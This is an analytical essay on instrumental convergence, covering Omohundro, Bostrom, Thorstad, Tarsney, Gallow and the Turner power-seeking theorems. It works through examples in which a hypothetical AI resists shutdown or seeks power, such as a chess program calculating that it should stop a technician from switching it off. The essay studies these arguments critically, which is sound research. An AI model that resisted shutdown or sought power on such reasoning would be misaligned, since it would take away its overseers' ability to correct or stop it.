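# What an agent needs before instrumental convergence applies to it

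## The claim, and the parts of a utility maximiser

Instrumental convergence is the claim that a wide range of final goals gives agents reason to pursue the same intermediate goals. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an intermediate goal as a means. For example, a person who wants to cure a disease and a person who wants to build a cathedral both need money, and both need to stay alive long enough to finish. The claim matters to people who study advanced AI partly because it would let them predict some of what a machine will do without knowing its final goal, and partly because the usual intermediate goals, staying in operation and gaining resources, could bring a capable machine into conflict with the people running it.

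*The Basic AI Drives*, by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2008), argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", by which he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Self-protection is one of them. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) gives the example of a chess-playing robot. If its goal is to play good chess, and being off means playing no chess, then it should try to stay on. The argument is easy to follow partly because it assumes so much about the robot: that it can affect its off switch, knows what the switch does, cares about games it has not started yet, and does whatever serves those games best.

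Omohundro's other main example is resources, meaning matter, usable energy, space and time. He wrote that an agent with more of them can do better at nearly anything it wants. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, takes this claim as its central case. It applies the claim to machines with four different goals: making paperclips, making diamonds, keeping one button pressed for as long as possible, and filling the galaxy with happy civilisations. Even the button-presser, which needs very little to press the button, has a use for fortifications around the button and for energy stores to keep the fortifications in repair.

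The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the claim its name and its standard wording. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) held that some intermediate goals make success more likely for agents with very different final goals, in very different situations, and he inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He argued that if an agent's final goal extends some way into the future, then in many scenarios its future actions can make the goal more likely to be achieved. The agent therefore has a reason now to preserve itself, even if it places no value on its own survival. On resources, he went further than Omohundro's sentence, arguing that even a machine that cared only about its home planet could use the rest of the cosmos to build computers that plan better and defences that last longer. But he allowed that an agent may lose more than it gains by seeking more resources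 if it lacks technology that makes expansion easy, or if its rivals have already taken what there is.

An agent can preserve itself or gather resources without having a separate urge to do so. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" for this reason, and pointed out that people have no drive to fill out tax returns, but most do it because they see what happens if they don't. Any convergent behaviour comes from the method an agent uses to get from its goal to its actions, so it could well depend on which method that is.

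### Three claims in one

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates two claims in Bostrom's sentence. The first, which he calls Goal Realization, is that several things would raise the chance of an agent's final goal being achieved, for a wide range of goals and situations. The second, Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Bostrom treats Goal Pursuit as following from Goal Realization, but Thorstad doubts that it does. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

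He adds Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the much stronger claim that many agents would pursue such things so far that their success would permanently disempower humanity. Arguments for existential risk from power-seeking AI depend on this claim. Most people pursue money to some extent, but few rob banks for it, and hardly anyone tries to control the world.

The bank example, though, depends on what the agent values rather than how it chooses. A perfect utility maximiser with Thorstad's scruples built into its utility function would also leave the bank alone. Thorstad mentions a gap that matters more here, but sets it aside. He notes that many arguments from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit assume that artificial agents have goals and optimise for them, often in roughly the sense of maximising expected utility, and that this assumption is not obviously true.

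How far we can loosen the definition of "utility maximiser" before the claim no longer applies is mostly a question about Goal Pursuit. The inference to Goal Pursuit fails somewhere between an agent that fits the textbook definition exactly and a program with no goals in any useful sense, about which instrumental convergence implies nothing. Goal Realization holds across this whole range because it concerns means and ends, not how the agent works. For example, staying on would help a chess program win games whether it plans its moves or reads them out of a table. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit depends partly on how the agent chooses, but also on how much it can do and what else it values.

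### Utility and expected utility

A utility function is a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. An expected utility maximiser is an agent that always picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. For each option it takes every outcome that might result, multiplies the outcome's utility by its probability given that option, and adds up the products:

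EU(option) = Σ P(outcome | option) × U(outcome)

Suppose a chess program's utility is the number of games it wins today, and a technician plans to switch it off at noon. If it lets her, it wins 4 games before noon and none after. If it tries to stop her, it has a 70% chance of succeeding, and if it succeeds it plays until midnight and wins 10 games in total. Otherwise, she notices the attempt first thing in the morning and cuts the power before it wins any. Letting her switch it off has an expected utility of 4. Resisting has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, so the maximiser resists. If its chance of success were below 40%, it would comply.

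The sizes of the utilities matter here, as well as their order. A second program might also prefer ten wins to four and four to none, but assign them utilities of 10, 9 and 0. Resisting is still worth 7, but complying is now worth 9, so the program lets the technician switch it off. The two programs rank the outcomes identically but act differently, because the second has little to gain from six extra wins and a lot to lose. When the result of every option is certain, the order alone determines the choice.

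To explain why a machine would work like this, Omohundro appeals to the expected utility theorem in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a ten-minute presentation of the paper. The theorem is a result from the foundations of economics, which he traces back to John von Neumann. On his reading, an agent that does not behave as if it maximised expected utility is vulnerable to losing resources without getting anything it values in return. He gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who therefore drives in circles, using up time and energy without ending up better off. A machine that can rewrite itself would look for such vulnerabilities and remove them wherever the repair took few enough resources, and in the limit it would become the rational agent of economics. AI Impacts, a research organisation, reconstructs the underlying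 idea as advice that, whatever you care about, you do best to put consistent numbers on it and maximise the expected sum.

The strength of this argument that machines will come to resemble utility maximisers depends on their surroundings. Bostrom observed that an agent loses little by having somewhat incoherent beliefs if it expects to meet no clever bookmakers or refuses to bet, and it may save itself effort. The same seems true of preferences, though he was writing about probabilities. Someone with circular preferences among cities wastes no petrol if they never drive between them. So a machine may well stop short of the ideal, and it is worth knowing which departures from it would make a difference.

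The standard statements also differ in how much they assume. Arbital formalises the claim as one about the policy with the highest expected utility, and adds that one can reason about a sufficiently capable agent as if it followed that policy. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation doesn't use a utility function. He takes intelligence to be skill at "prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", and assumes only that the agent has a goal that concerns the future.

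### The ingredients

An expected utility maximiser has several components, and an agent could lack any one of them while keeping most or all of the others. The chess program illustrates what each component contributes.

An agent first needs options. The program in the calculation resisted because resisting was on its list of options. Without that option, the best it can do is 4 games, with no resistance at noon. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018), a post on a Utrecht University blog, uses this point to object to Omohundro. It argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only inside the search space in which its designers defined it, so the idea that more computing power would lead the program to step outside that space makes no sense. This seems right for a program that can output only chess moves. But Omohundro defines an intelligent system as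 one that takes actions in the world, and a robot with arms, or a program that can type commands into the computer it runs on, has options that affect its own power supply. The objection shows that an agent's options matter, but not that they will always be so limited.

The agent also needs a world model, which is whatever it uses to predict the results of its actions. The chess program had to know that a technician was coming and that it would win no more games after her visit. According to Arbital, a system will not see more computing power as useful unless it understands that it is a program and that it tends to achieve more when it runs on more. Arbital also allows that a system could end up seeking computing power without having worked out why it helps. If the programmers happen to add computing power and the system then does better, training may reinforce whatever behaviour accompanied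 the addition.

A ranking of outcomes gives an agent preferences among the outcomes it predicts. A weather model predicts storms but doesn't rank sunshine above them, so we can't infer anything about its behaviour from the fact that it would predict more storms if it stayed on.

A ranking is complete if, for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or holds them equally good. An agent with incomplete preferences leaves some pairs unranked. For example, it may have no preference between ten scrappy wins and four beautiful ones, yet not regard them as equal, since adding an eleventh scrappy win would still leave it with no preference. The ranking is consistent if it contains no circles like the one through Memphis. A utility function guarantees both properties because it assigns each outcome a number. Any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, and numbers cannot be ordered in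 a circle. A complete and consistent ranking is the ingredient that comes most directly from economics, and the one least visible in Bostrom's version of the argument.

A utility maximiser also follows the rule of picking the option with the highest expected utility. An agent could have all the parts described so far and instead be a satisficer, which accepts any option that meets a threshold. If the chess program accepted any option with at least 4 expected wins, complying and resisting would both qualify, and we couldn't tell from its description which it would choose. The rule also affects how far an agent pursues its goal. Bostrom imagines an expected utility maximiser whose final goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can still raise the probability that there really are 32 by checking repeatedly, and it can keep gathering resources for more checks as long as no other action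 has a higher expected utility.

An argument for convergence must show that a means is better than the alternatives for most goals, not just that it helps, because a maximiser chooses the means that helps most. Arbital gives the example of a traveller who could get to San Francisco by buying a $20,000 plane ticket. That beats staying at home, but another seller offers a ticket for $400. "Gain resources" is broad enough that doing without them is rarely the better plan, but a narrower strategy, such as mining them with pickaxes, has many more competitors.

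Concern for later times is easy to overlook because most everyday goals include it. If the chess program values only the games it wins before noon, complying still gives it 4, but the value of resisting drops to 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 0 = 2.8. Staying on in the afternoon adds nothing it values, and a failed attempt to resist loses it the morning's games. The program has the same options and knowledge as before and still maximises utility, but it no longer has a reason to resist being switched off for the afternoon. This is why Bostrom's argument begins with a goal that extends into the future.

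The last ingredient is a way of searching for plans, which the formula for expected utility doesn't specify. An agent can plan forwards from the present, using its world model to predict where each action leads. Or it can use backchaining, which starts from a wanted outcome and works back to the steps that would bring it about. For example, to win games this evening, the program must be running this evening, so it must still have power after noon, so something has to be done about the technician. If the agent can search through every possible plan, the two methods arrive at the same answer. Real searches cover only some plans, so the methods may give different answers. A forward planner finds the trick with the technician only if it tries that action and looks far enough ahead to see it pay off, whereas backchaining identifies "stay on" as a separate step. Backchaining is therefore a natural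 candidate for an ingredient that could make much of the claim true of an agent without a full utility function.

These parts are not fully separable. An agent with no ranking cannot have a complete one, and concern for later times is a feature of what the ranking covers. But an agent can have an incomplete ranking, or have a complete ranking and not follow the rule of picking the best option.

### The four-outcome example

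The effect of removing a part is easier to see in a case with few enough outcomes to count. An agent can either let itself be shut down (Off), which leads to outcome A, or stay in operation (On), which lets it choose later among outcomes B, C and D. The agent knows all of this, and no outcome depends on chance. It therefore needs only an order of preference over the outcomes, and the size of the gaps between their utilities doesn't matter.

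Four outcomes have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 strict rankings, meaning rankings without ties. Suppose that all 24 are equally likely. If a maximiser chooses On, it will later take whichever of B, C and D it likes best, so On is worth as much to it as the best of those three. It therefore chooses Off only if it ranks A first. A comes first in 6 of the 24 rankings, so the agent chooses On in the other 18, or 75% of cases.

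The agents in the 18 cases need not dislike being off. One that ranks the outcomes B, A, C, D prefers A to two of the three outcomes it could get by staying on, but it still chooses On because that lets it get B. The tendency to stay on appears even though none of the rankings includes survival as such. This is a small example of Omohundro's point about the chess robot.

The 75% is the baseline for judging the effect of any change to the agent. A figure of 50% would mean no tendency either way, as with agents that toss a coin between Off and On regardless of what each leads to. A figure below 50% would mean a tendency towards shutdown.

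The figure depends on how many outcomes the agent can reach by choosing On. With n outcomes, and all rankings equally likely, a maximiser chooses On in n out of n + 1 cases, so one outcome gives 50% and 99 outcomes give 99%. Arbital, in a rough formal version of the claim, calls a strategy convergent if it suits at least 90% of the utility functions under consideration, a threshold it describes as arbitrary. The example's three outcomes fall short of that threshold, which requires at least nine. The example is useful for comparing different kinds of agent, but the 75% does not estimate how often a real machine would resist being switched off.

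The result depends heavily on the assumption that all rankings are equally likely. An agent chooses On unless it ranks A first, and nothing in the layout of the options fixes the probability of that at one quarter. If developers trained their agents so that half of them ranked A first, the share choosing On would fall to 50%, and if nine in ten did, it would fall to 10%, even though every agent would still be maximising perfectly. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher who publishes as TurnTrout, argues more generally that instrumental convergence needs two kinds of assumption, one about how goals are distributed among AI systems and one about how a system turns its goals into plans. The 24 equally likely rankings are an assumption of the first kind, while the options, the world model, the rule of choice and the method of search belong to the second. Neither kind determines what a particular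 agent will do. Arbital gives the example of someone who treasures a certain oak tree and won't cut it down for wood, no matter how many of the utility functions they might have had would recommend it.

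## What can be proved when the agent has a full utility function

The four-outcome example covers a single choice between two options, and several theorems extend its result to much larger classes of situations. They all assume that the agent has a complete utility function and always picks the best option, leaving only its goals unspecified. No one in the debate assumes more than this about how the agent chooses, so these results are the standard for judging weaker kinds of agent.

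### Counting reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved the best-known theorems of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They work with Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. A Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability of reaching each next state given the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and the agent receives that reward whenever it is in the state. A policy assigns an action to each state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible, usually with later rewards counting for less. The reward function is a restricted kind of utility function because the value of a whole history must be a sum of the rewards for its states.

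The running example is a small environment in which the agent starts at a junction. It can enter a room on the left, a room on the right, or a shutdown state that it can never leave. The left room has one state where the agent can stay indefinitely and the right room has two, so there are four such states counting shutdown.

Turner and colleagues show that avoiding shutdown is optimal for "most" reward functions. They define "most" using the collection of reward functions produced by rearranging one function's values among the states in every possible way. An action is optimal for most reward functions if, in every such collection, it is optimal for at least as many members as the alternative is. The 24 rankings in the four-outcome example are one such collection, produced by assigning the values 4, 3, 2 and 1 to A, B, C and D in every possible order.

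The proof that shutdown is rarely optimal is simplest for an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, because then only the place where it ends up matters. If a reward function makes shutdown the best place to end up, swapping shutdown's reward with that of another place where the agent could stay makes the other place best. The agent must then avoid shutdown, since a shutdown state leads nowhere else. Each reward function that favours shutdown therefore pairs with one that favours avoiding it, and if there is a third place to stay, some that favour avoiding it are left unpaired. In the four-outcome example, the 6 rankings with A first pair with the 6 that have B first, and the 12 with C or D first all favour On.

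Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, raised the weak guarantee of "at least half" to at least three-quarters for the junction environment. This matches the 75% in the four-outcome example for roughly the same reason, since shutdown is one of four places where the agent can stay. They conclude that the tendency gets stronger as an environment allows more swaps of this kind, and suggest that perhaps only one in a million reward functions would make it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately. But these reward functions cover every possible configuration of the game, and most are nothing like Pac-Man's actual score.

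Turner and colleagues also define a state's power as, roughly, the average reward per step that an optimal agent can get after leaving that state, where the average runs over possible reward functions. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a shutdown state has a power of 1/2, because the agent can only get that state's reward. A state with a choice of two places to stay has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. In the four-outcome example, Off has a power of 1/2 and On, with three places to stay, has a power of 3/4.

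This definition assumes that the agent knows which actions lead where. It oddly implies that we all have the power to win the lottery, since some policy picks the winning ticket. Turner and colleagues give a second definition for imperfect agents and illustrate it with an environment that has five final states. Two of these are each reached by a single action hidden among an astronomically large number of others. With random rewards as before, an agent that knows nothing about the layout and acts at random has a power of 1/2. An agent that knows the way to three of the final states has a power of 3/4, and one that knows the way to all five has 5/6. So the power of a position depends partly on the agent's world model.

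Optimal agents don't always seek power, so the paper's definition of power doesn't by itself guarantee that they will. In one small environment from the paper, one move leads to a position with a power of 3/4 and another to a position with a power of 2/3, yet the move to the lower-power position is optimal with a probability of 2/3. Going for more power there is a detour for most reward functions.

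The theorems apply to finite environments and optimal policies. Turner and colleagues point out that learned policies are rarely optimal, and they say they haven't proved that superintelligent AI would seek power. They conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. An earlier theorem by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2016) deals with resources directly, but it assumes an environment made of separate regions, an agent that allocates resources among them, and particular rules for how resources spent at one step generate more at the next. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, objects that results with such specific assumptions give only limited support to a claim about a wide range of goals and situations.

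### Ranking situations by power

Tarsney uses decision trees instead. At some points in a tree the agent chooses the branch, and at others chance determines it. Every path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. Each strategy for choosing branches assigns a probability to every outcome, and Tarsney calls this assignment a lottery. Roughly, an agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

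His "random agent" is an expected utility maximiser whose utilities are randomly drawn numbers between 0 and 1. The draw has to be symmetric, meaning that swapping utilities between outcomes gives an equally likely utility function. It also has to give some probability to every region of possible utility functions, and no probability to agents that value all outcomes equally, since those would have no goals. If two options tie, the agent picks between them at random.

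Tarsney then defines three strengths of convergence for an agent choosing between two situations, one of which gives it more power. Convergence is weak if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful situation as the other, strict if it is more likely to choose the more powerful one, and absolute if it is certain to. Each claim must hold for every random draw that meets the conditions. The table gives his four definitions of "more power", with the strongest convergence he proves for each.

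| Definition | Situation X gives more power than Y if | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers every lottery that Y offers, and more | Strict |
| Interiority | Every lottery that Y offers lies inside the range that X offers, with room to move in all directions | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion holds once we relabel the outcomes | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | Interiority holds once we relabel the outcomes | Strict |

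Inclusion applies to the four-outcome example if we change it so that an agent that stays on can still choose A later. On then offers everything that Off does, so it is never worse. The 18 agents who rank another outcome first choose On as before. The 6 who rank A first are indifferent and toss a coin, so on average 21 of the 24 agents, or 87.5%, choose On. Tarsney's proof has the same structure. Extra lotteries can't make an agent worse off, and they make it better off for some utility functions.

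Interiority gives a stronger result because the agent can improve on anything it could have done in the weaker situation by moving a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. Any agent that prefers some outcomes to others therefore prefers the stronger situation, and would accept some small risk of a bad outcome to reach it.

Tarsney thinks several of the usual intermediate goals are roughly cases of inclusion or interiority. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent could presumably get the same lottery by doing nothing. Free information never takes lotteries away, because the agent can ignore it. He is more cautious about money, energy and computing power, because treating them as helpful for every possible end takes quite a bit of idealisation.

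The original four-outcome example, in which staying on rules out A, falls under permuted inclusion. Neither option includes the other, but if we relabel A as B, On offers everything that Off does. Tarsney shows that this relation alone guarantees only weak convergence. In his counterexample, going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down gives a choice between two lotteries over the same outcomes, with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 or 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Going down gives more power by this definition, since swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns the lottery from going up into the first of these. But both lotteries available from going down move probability from outcome 1 to outcome 2, so only agents who prefer outcome 2 to outcome 1 go down, and they are as numerous as those who go up.

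Permuted interiority fixes this. Across agents, the relabelled copy of the weaker situation is preferred as often as the original, and the extra room around the copy leads some otherwise undecided agents to prefer the stronger situation. It doesn't sway all of them, because some agents like only the outcomes that the weaker situation offers.

### No complete scale of power

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so inclusion and interiority rarely apply to them. The two permuted definitions cover more cases but still leave many pairs of situations unranked. Tarsney's fifth proposition is that no measure of power can both rank every pair of situations and predict which one a random agent would choose.

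We can see why with four outcomes. Suppose an agent can choose either a block or a boost. The block lets it rule out one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. The boost lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the other three with 1/6 each. An easily pleased agent, which gives three outcomes a utility of 1 and the other 0, prefers the block because its expected utility is 1 instead of 5/6. A hard-to-please agent, which gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the rest 0, prefers the boost because its expected utility is 1/2 instead of 1/3.

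This holds whichever outcomes the agents like, so a population of either type can be symmetric. Adding small random variation to the utilities satisfies Tarsney's other conditions. Whether most agents choose the block or the boost depends on which type is more common, and we can't infer that from the fact that no outcome is favoured in advance. The original four-outcome example avoids this problem because its outcomes are certain. With any symmetric draw that produces no ties, each outcome is the agent's favourite a quarter of the time, and 75% of agents choose On.

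An agent's behaviour is easiest to predict when it has a chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No situation has a higher expected utility for any maximiser. Absolute power may well be impossible, but Tarsney shows that near-absolute power is nearly as attractive, because a small change in the lotteries available to an agent makes only a small change in their expected utility. He adds that an agent whose prospects are already very good may still turn down near-absolute power, as may one for which seeking power has serious downsides. If future AI systems live in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people come nowhere near absolute power and pursuing it is risky, he thinks convergence may be of little help in predicting what they will do.

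### Randomly drawn desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow reaches a more sceptical conclusion from a similar starting point. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. He assumes that we expect every way the world could go to satisfy her equally well on average; that she is as likely to like each one more than average by any given amount as to like it less by that amount; and that her attitude to one tells us nothing about her attitude to another. He then asks which choices would be rational for her.

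If Sia faces a one-off choice between two options with different consequences, each is equally likely to be the better one. The 75% figure is consistent with this because an agent that chooses On gets to choose again. If staying on instead led to B, C or D at random, with a chance of 1/3 each, then by Gallow's result Off and On would be equally likely to be the better option. The tendency to stay on in the example therefore comes from the later choice, and survival alone would not produce it.

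One of the three biases Gallow finds is that Sia is more likely to choose options that leave less to chance, at least when she has three or more options and her desires follow a normal distribution. An option that could lead to many different results has an expected utility near the middle, because the good and bad results average out. A more certain option is more likely to be very good or very bad for her, so it is more likely to rank first. The effect can be small. In one of his illustrations, three options have a 38%, 33% and 29% chance of ranking first.

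She is also biased towards keeping her desires in many cases. Suppose that she can choose between prizes a and b if she keeps her current desires, but will certainly choose a if she changes them. Gallow lets her care about the change itself, so there are three results: keeping her desires and getting a, keeping them and getting b, and changing them and getting a. If we draw her attitudes to all three from the same distribution, then by the same reasoning as in the four-outcome case, she has a two-thirds chance of liking one of the first two best.

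The last bias is towards options that allow more choices later. Gallow describes a game in which Sia can take today's prize and end the game, or wait for a different prize tomorrow. She will probably wait, because today's prize would have to beat every later one. He argues that this holds both for an agent that sticks to a plan and for one that predicts what its later self will want.

This bias is close to what Turner and colleagues found, but Gallow denies that it amounts to self-preservation. Keeping options open often goes along with staying alive, though it can also mean risking death. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that keeps her alive but ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a 1-in-6 chance of dying. If she survives, she gets the same choice again, and so on. An agent that picks a plan and sticks to it will probably play, because most possible plans begin with playing.

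He thinks these biases are too weak to make an existential catastrophe the default outcome of building a superintelligence, as Bostrom suggested. A bias can raise an option's probability without making it likely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either. It's also unclear whether the biases would favor getting rid of humans. A world without humans might give Sia more choices because no one could switch her off, or fewer because other agents tend to force decisions on her. A plan to remove humanity might leave a lot to chance, because its success would depend on how people reacted. Humans might also threaten her current desires or help satisfy them.

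Gallow also gives an example in which the usual means are too slow. If Sia's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, she'd be irrational to gather resources or improve her mind first.

Tarsney says that precise probabilities are in a sense beside the point, since even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is enough to worry about. This seems right when the agent's only options are staying on and shutting down. It has less force against Gallow's point about eliminating humanity, because that is one plan among a huge number, and his results don't put its probability anywhere near 50%.

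### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad objects to the theorems of Turner and colleagues on three grounds. The first, which he calls premise shifting, is that they do not prove the claim on which the argument for catastrophe relies. That claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that many agents would pursue things like power far enough to disempower humanity. A result about avoiding shutdown is more useful later in the argument, as a reply to the objection that people could just switch off an agent that was trying to take over. Thorstad also points out that Turner and colleagues define power as a good position from which to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so an agent could want power in order to save the whales.

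The best reply is Tarsney's argument about near-absolute power, which the whale-saver would also want if it had a good chance of getting it and would give up little in the attempt. But an agent can seek power without taking it from others. Tarsney imagines a group ordering a pizza, where everyone is so deferential that anyone could get whatever toppings they asked for, which gives them all absolute power over the order at once. He thinks power becomes at least partly a contest when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, but he leaves the formal work on this to others. The premise-shifting objection therefore succeeds against using the theorems to argue for catastrophe, but not against the narrower claim that most utility maximisers, on a suitable way of counting, would avoid shutdown.

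Thorstad's Dreamland objection challenges that way of counting. Suppose engineers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, it contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do in either of the two rooms. The theorem that showed most reward functions disfavour shutdown then shows that most favour entering Dreamland.

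Thorstad argues that this leaves Turner and colleagues with two bad options. They can accept the conclusion, in which case the danger has an easy fix. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much the same and value them similarly. He has some sympathy with this answer, but thinks it gives up the counting argument. If a large network is no more attractive than a single state, we can't learn much about how attractive shutdown is from the fact that it is a single state.

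In the four-outcome example, 75% of agents choose On. If A is split into nine distinguishable outcomes, and an agent that chooses Off can pick among them, there are twelve outcomes, each equally likely to be the agent's favourite. Only three of them require staying on, so the share choosing On falls to 25%. The nine outcomes could differ only in which of nine shelves the machine sits on while it is off.

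If the agent values all nine outcomes equally, they behave like a single outcome and the figure goes back to 75%. It's sensible to reply that hardly anyone's goals depend on the shelf, but that relies on knowing something about which goals are likely, and the counting argument was supposed to work without that knowledge.

A better reply uses Tarsney's inclusion relation. A machine that stays on today can usually still be off tomorrow, so suppose that an agent choosing On can enter any of the nine off-outcomes later. On is then never worse than Off, however we divide the outcomes. Agents whose favourite is B, C or D choose On, and the rest toss a coin, so the share choosing On is 3/12 + 1/2 × 9/12, or 62.5%. Splitting A more finely brings this share closer to 50% but never below it. But if waiting makes the off-outcomes even slightly worse, all the agents who would have tossed a coin choose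 Off, and the share drops back to 25%.

Dividing outcomes and weighting them are two ways of doing the same thing. When outcomes are certain and staying on rules out the off-outcomes, the share of agents choosing On is the probability that an agent's favourite outcome requires it to stay on. Splitting A into nine outcomes, each as likely as B to be the favourite, gives being off nine times the weight of B. If each of the nine is only a ninth as likely as B to be the favourite, the share choosing On is 75% again.

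We can also change the weights without splitting anything. Training that favours A lowers the share of agents choosing On, but other weights raise it. If developers mostly want work that a machine can do only while it is running, B, C and D might each be nine times as likely as A to be an agent's favourite. Then 27 in 28 agents, or about 96%, choose On. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they count every reassignment of rewards equally when they say "most", even though we might expect some to be more likely than others.

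Thorstad's last objection, which he calls motivational inertness, is that those reassignments may have little bearing on what a real agent does. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and everything else at 2 or less will shut itself down, even if most reassignments of its values would have led it to do something else. The reassignments would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with those values, but Thorstad doubts that this is true of an intelligent agent with reasonable training. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and doesn't think it was just luck that he didn't end up with these values reversed. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would greatly increase the number of reassignments that favour a crime, without making him much more likely to commit one.

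This seems right about what the theorems can predict on their own. Tarsney more or less agrees. His random agent represents our ignorance about an agent's goals, and he says he has given no argument that real AI systems will have goals anything like random ones. He also leaves open what happens if agents have preferences about their own actions. Turner and colleagues recognise that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. Thorstad's example assumes that moral training works about as well on a superintelligent machine as it did on him, and none of these theorems addresses whether it would.

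*The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid the problem by not using a distribution over goals. In reply to Gallow, it argues that if a goal requires an agent to keep running for some time, then shutting the agent down before that time makes the goal less well achieved, by definition. But the argument covers only goals that require continued operation, so we would still need to know how many agents have such goals. It also gives the direction of the incentive but not its size, and the paper concedes that this is not enough to predict what an agent will do.

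## Agents that do not pick the best option

In the theorems so far, every agent picks the best option. Real machines make mistakes, and some researchers want to build machines that deliberately settle for less than the best. We can test how much the argument depends on this assumption by keeping an agent's values for outcomes fixed and changing only the rule it uses to choose.

In the four-outcome example, many such changes make no difference on average. Take any rule that selects one of A, B, C and D by looking only at their values. It has some probability p₁ of selecting the outcome with the highest value, p₂ of selecting the second highest, and so on, and the four probabilities add up to 1. Because the rule ignores the labels, these probabilities are the same for all 24 rankings. A comes first in 6 of the rankings, second in 6, third in 6 and last in 6. The average probability of selecting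 A is therefore

(p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄) / 4 = 1/4

The agent chooses On the other 75% of the time, just as a maximiser does.

For example, a satisficer that accepts its top two outcomes and picks between them at random has p₁ = p₂ = 1/2. A is in the top two in 12 of the 24 rankings, and the satisficer picks it half the time in those, so it chooses Off in 25% of cases.

Agents that choose noisily also choose On in 75% of cases. In Boltzmann rationality, a standard model of noisy choice, the probability of selecting an outcome is proportional to exp(U/T), where U is the outcome's utility and T, the temperature, sets the amount of noise. With utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and a temperature of 1, the agent selects its favourite 64% of the time and the others 24%, 9% and 3% of the time. More noise brings these figures closer together, but they still add up to 100%, so the share choosing On stays at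 75%. Even an agent that always selects the outcome with the lowest utility chooses On in 75% of cases, because A comes last in only 6 of the 24 rankings.

### Retargetability

Turner and Tadepalli prove a general version of this in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. Suppose a decision procedure has a setting θ, such as a utility function, whose entries we can rearrange. The procedure is retargetable from Off to On if some fixed rearrangement of θ makes it favour On whenever it favoured Off before. For a maximiser, swapping the utilities of A and B does this, as in the earlier pairing of rankings.

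A stronger version of the definition counts the rearrangements. Let p(On | θ) be the probability that the procedure, with setting θ, ends in an outcome that requires staying on, and define p(Off | θ) in the same way. The procedure is retargetable n times over if there are n rearrangements φ₁, …, φₙ that meet three conditions for every θ with p(Off | θ) > p(On | θ):

1. p(On | φᵢθ) > p(Off | φᵢθ) for each i.
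2. Each φᵢθ is a setting that the procedure could have.
3. Different rearrangements never produce the same new setting, even from different starting settings.

The theorem is that, among all the rearranged versions of any setting,

number of versions favouring On ≥ n × number of versions favouring Off

In the proof, each version that favours Off produces n versions that favour On, and the third condition ensures that we count none of them twice. For the maximiser in the four-outcome example, n is 3, because we can swap A's utility with that of B, C or D. The 6 rankings with A first therefore produce the other 18.

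This count excludes ties. The satisficer that picks at random from its top two favours On in 12 rankings, is evenly split in the other 12 and never favours Off, so the inequality holds easily. The 75% comes instead from averaging its probabilities, as in the proof above.

The setting doesn't have to be a utility function. In one toy procedure in the paper, the setting is a number from 1 to 6, and Pac-Man dies only if the number is 1. He therefore survives under five of the six settings, although the procedure doesn't value anything.

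Turner and Tadepalli show that the result covers maximisers, minimisers, Boltzmann-rational agents, satisficers that choose at random among acceptable options, and agents that draw a few options at random and take the best of them. They then extend it to any procedure whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of the options, even one that picks only plans with an expected utility of exactly 1. Minimisers are on the list because minimising a utility function is the same as maximising its negative. Their inclusion suggests that the result depends little on how well an agent serves its own goals. More outcomes require staying on than being off, so if a procedure can end up at any of them, depending on its setting, most settings lead it to one that requires staying on.

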